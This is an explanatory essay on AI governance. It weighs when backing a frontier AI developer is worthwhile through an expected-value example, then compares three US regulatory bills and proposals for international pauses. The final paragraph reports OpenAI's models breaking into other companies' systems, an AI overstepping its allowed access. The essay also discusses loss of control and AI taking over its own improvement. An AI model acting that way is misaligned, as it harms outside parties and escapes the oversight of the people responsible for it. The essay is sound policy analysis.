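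The computer scientist Stuart Russell, who signed the Statement, says it is "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense" because it only requires adequate safety measures. For now, though, it would work as a moratorium with no end date. Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, has found no reliable proof that current safety methods will work for more powerful systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). This lack of proof is also the best argument for the Statement, because a company that cannot meet the condition is asking everyone else to accept a risk it does not know how to control.

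Most Americans seem to agree with the signatories, although the evidence comes from the institute's own poll. In that poll, 64 per cent of Americans thought nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable, and 5 per cent supported the current unregulated development. The institute's president, Max Tegmark, concluded that 95 per cent do not want a race to superintelligence, but the poll does not show this, because some of the 95 per cent may have had no opinion.

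### A worked example

Suppose that building advanced AI safely is worth 100 to society and that failure costs 400. These figures are invented, as are the chances of success: 95 per cent if the developer keeps a safety condition and 70 per cent if not. The expected value of supporting the project is then:

condition kept: 0.95 × 100 − 0.05 × 400 = 75

condition broken: 0.70 × 100 − 0.30 × 400 = −50

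If q is the probability that the developer keeps the condition, and withholding support is worth 0, support makes sense only when:

75q − 50(1 − q) > 0, so q > 0.4

Now suppose that rivals will build the technology anyway, less carefully, so that withholding support is worth −20. Support then needs to be better only than −20:

75q − 50(1 − q) > −20, so q > 0.24

A supporter who thinks the company has a 30 per cent chance of keeping its word should refuse in the first case but agree in the second, where the company is no more trustworthy but the alternative is worse.

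This is a legitimate argument, but it can justify supporting almost anyone. If withholding support were worth −50, any chance above zero that the developer would keep the condition would justify support. Supporters of every company can make the same argument about the other companies, and together they can bring about the race they all fear. If they could all agree to withhold support, withholding would again be worth 0 and the threshold would return to 0.4.

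The four positions can all be reasonable under different assumptions. Someone who thinks companies will keep their promises more than 40 per cent of the time can support them without a law. Someone who thinks companies will keep them only 20 per cent of the time, but 80 per cent with a regulator, should insist on binding rules. If failure loses 4,000 instead of 400, the project is worth −105 even when the developer is certain to keep the condition, and it would be worth starting only if success were almost 98 per cent likely, which is close to the signatories' view. If success is 94 per cent likely without the condition, keeping it adds only 5, and the harm from a long delay could easily outweigh that.

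Much of the disagreement is therefore about facts that nobody yet knows. The historical record does not give a value for q either, because the best-known cases probably make broken promises look more common than they are. A supporter can learn more from who judges whether the condition is met and what the developer would lose by breaking it. Anthropic judged its own compliance with its Responsible Scaling Policy, and it dropped its promise to pause before that promise required it to.

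### What happens once the money is spent

Supporters in the example make one decision and cannot change it. In practice they may be able to leave when they discover a breach. Suppose they can stop the project before any disaster, at a cost of 10. A broken condition then costs them 10 instead of 50, and the threshold falls from 0.4 to about 0.12:

75q − 10(1 − q) > 0, so q > 10/85

It can make sense for supporters to back a developer they do not much trust if they can withdraw with little loss to themselves, would learn of a breach in time, and would stop the project by withdrawing.

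Sunk investment makes stopping worse than continuing after a breach. Once hospitals, banks and government departments rely on a system, stopping it might be worth −60, compared with −50 for continuing, so sensible supporters would carry on. The threshold then goes back up to 0.4. A developer who foresees this also has less reason to keep the condition, so q probably falls.

The developer's need for supporters changes too. Investors can demand a safety condition before they buy new shares, but once the company has their money, a disappointed shareholder can only sell to someone else. A company also needs investors less once it is profitable, and Karpf notes that by September, as Anthropic prepared its share sale, it had made a profit two quarters in a row. Researchers can similarly lose influence if AI takes over more of their work.

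Supporters should therefore ask the developer to meet a condition before they provide what it needs. A funder can pay in instalments, and a government department can buy a system on a short contract while keeping its old one running. Sweden's utilities produced a waste plan quickly because they could not fuel two nearly finished reactors without it. A government could similarly make a new data centre or model wait, though a finished but idle data centre would also put pressure on the government to accept weak evidence.

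### Does conditional support give cover to a race?

Some critics think conditional support makes things worse. A company that promises to be careful attracts staff, money and political goodwill, uses them to build faster, and then weakens the promise. Rivals speed up to keep pace.

In the example, suppose the true chance that a company will keep its condition is 20 per cent, but an impressive safety policy leads people to believe it is 60 per cent. They expect support to be worth 25, but it is worth −25. Without the policy, they would have withheld support and got 0. A weak condition can therefore do more harm than no condition if people would otherwise have withheld support.

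Anthropic's lobbying gives the critics some evidence. The company has long argued that leading the industry gives it influence in Washington to press for strong rules. In October 2026 Politico published a draft federal bill that Anthropic had been circulating to legislators. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, judged it much weaker than a bill already before Congress and thought it might make a dangerous model legally harder to stop than it already was. Such a bill is hard to reconcile with Amodei's call for the government to have the power to block releases. Four days after the leak, Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, reported that the company would change the draft.

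Anthropic's retreat also counts against the objection. Safety advocates had some influence over the company because it cared what they thought, and they used that influence. Pressure has also come from inside leading AI companies. More than 1,300 of their employees, including some chief executives and chief scientists, signed the "Pacing the Frontier" statement in July, according to the Office of Congressman Whitesides. If everyone worried about safety had refused to work in the industry, fewer insiders would have asked for a slower pace.

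The objection is strongest against supporters who stay whatever happens. A researcher who joins a company because it promised to pause, and stays after it drops the promise, may still have good reasons to be there, but the promise is no longer one of them. Supporters can partly answer the critics by saying publicly, before a promise is broken, what would make them leave, and then leaving if it happens, even though this would require some personal sacrifice.

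### Three bills in Congress

As of early December 2026, Congress had passed none of its three serious proposals for regulating the most advanced AI. Each would create a new regulator in the Commerce Department to set up a system for testing models, and would let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws. The table compares the three proposals with two international ideas.

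| Proposal | Trigger | Judge | Sanction |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | For an emergency order, an imminent catastrophic risk | Independent organisations check companies, and the Commerce Secretary decides on emergencies | Suspension or restriction of a model |
| MONITOR Act | A planned release | Independent organisations test, and the regulator approves | No approval, no release |
| SAFE AI Act | Use inside the company or release outside it | Government evaluators working inside companies | Blocked release, civil penalties and liability for harm |
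| Manchester Compact | Not yet stated | Independent experts | Not yet stated |
| Verified joint pause | An agreed level of ability or speed of progress | Inspectors whom all sides accept | The others resume work |

Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards, so it relies most on emergency powers. The July version, as described in the Office of Congresswoman Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), would let the Commerce Secretary halt the development, release or internal use of a model after finding in writing that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The government would have to prove the danger, often quickly. That version would also require the Government Accountability Office to report each year on whether the organisations checking AI companies were independent of the industry. Such a check might have helped in the case of the firm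 that Facebook paid to assess its privacy controls.

According to *Congress Moves at Tech Pace*, a post on the forum LessWrong, the July version would require anyone who trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations to publish information and report incidents. Companies with $50 million in revenue that had spent $1 billion on AI development over three years would also need a published safety framework and a yearly independent audit. These triggers are easy to check. But as training methods improve, developers can build an equally dangerous model with less computing power, so a fixed computing threshold could fail to cover it.

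Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December, according to Targeted News Service. A company would need approval before releasing an advanced model, so judges and officials would not have to show that the model was dangerous to keep it off the market. But requiring approval for release would do less to control a model that a company uses privately to build the next one.

The SAFE AI Act, which Hashim and colleagues consider the strongest of the three, would also require government evaluators to test models against government standards before a company used them, even internally. Developers would be liable for unintended actions their models took against third parties. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal testing body, could limit how fast a company's models improve and require a set amount of human oversight, which would in effect let it ban fully automated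 AI research.

Liability gives companies a reason to prevent damage they could afford to pay for, but it is a weak deterrent against a catastrophe that would bankrupt them. The bill's other main weakness is that most of its rules would start only after 18 months, though emergency orders would be available almost at once. If Congress passed it in June 2027, those rules would take effect in December 2028. The bill is still a discussion draft, and one of its three sponsors is a Republican.

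All three bills would put the regulator in a department whose main job is to promote American business. The conflict of interest would be milder than the Atomic Energy Commission's, because the regulator would not be under orders to get any particular model built. But a Commerce Secretary who wanted American companies to beat foreign ones would also decide when to stop them.

### International proposals

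Britain will lead the G20 group of large economies in 2027 and wants it to agree a "Manchester Compact". The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) lists four "guardrails" for the compact: people could tell when AI was going wrong and step in, developers would report risks and incidents, independent experts could check their work, and the public could be confident that AI was a force for good. So far, the compact is a statement of aims. The announcement names no penalty for a country or company that falls short, though rivals might not sign if it did, and the AI Security Institute has yet to publish the detailed standards.

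A verified joint pause would address the argument about rivals, because if every leading developer stopped at once, withholding support from any of them would no longer give the lead to a more careless one. Mowshowitz counts five principles for legislation in Amodei's November essay. The last two are a speed limit to stop AI from fully taking over its own improvement and a broader effort to pace frontier development.

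Nobody has agreed to such a pause, and breaking it would be awkward to punish. If one developer cheated, the others could respond by resuming work, but that would restart the race. Governments could add trade penalties or cut off the supply of chips, which would hurt the cheater more than everyone else. They would also need a way to detect cheating. The employees who signed "Pacing the Frontier" asked governments to help develop the necessary tools, so companies could not yet start a reliable pause.

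### Where history is a poor guide

AI is moving much faster than the earlier technologies did. The Atomic Energy Commission could spend a year and a half on hearings about emergency cooling while reactor designs stayed much the same. Amodei writes that four years earlier AI models could hardly produce one sensible line of code but now write most of the code at the leading AI companies. A rule based on this year's tests may be out of date before it takes effect. Sunk investment also builds up faster, so supporters have less time to use their influence.

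Control of AI is also more widely spread than control of nuclear technology was. Röhrlich notes that governments held most of the risky nuclear technology when they laid the foundations of international control in the 1950s, whereas companies lead the development of AI. Trained models are also harder to track than reactors, which an inspector can see from outside. A model is a file that a thief can copy, and revoking the developer's licence does not recover the copy.

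Competition between states affected nuclear technology too, and that history is discouraging. When American and British physicists began holding back papers on fission, the Soviet physicist Igor Kurchatov noticed the gap in the journals. He and his colleagues took it as confirmation that a bomb was possible and pressed Moscow harder to act, according to Issues in Science and Technology. A country that quietly slowed its AI research might alarm a rival in the same way, which is a reason to make any pause public and open to inspection.

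In 2023 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, cited the International Atomic Energy Agency as a precedent for regulating AI. Governments took more than a decade after the Second World War to create the agency. By then everyone knew what had happened at Hiroshima, although Röhrlich thinks it too simple to say that the shock persuaded leaders to stop the spread of nuclear weapons. AI has caused no comparable disaster, and some experts doubt that it could.

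If they are wrong, the first such disaster might be irreversible. Americans tightened the rules for reactors after Three Mile Island and for gene therapy after Jesse Gelsinger's death, but people could not correct their mistakes after losing control of AI for good. Smaller failures may still give some warning, as when OpenAI's models broke into other companies' systems in 2026. Supporters can use such incidents to judge whether a developer keeps its conditions under pressure, but they are less useful for judging whether its safeguards would hold against a much more capable system.
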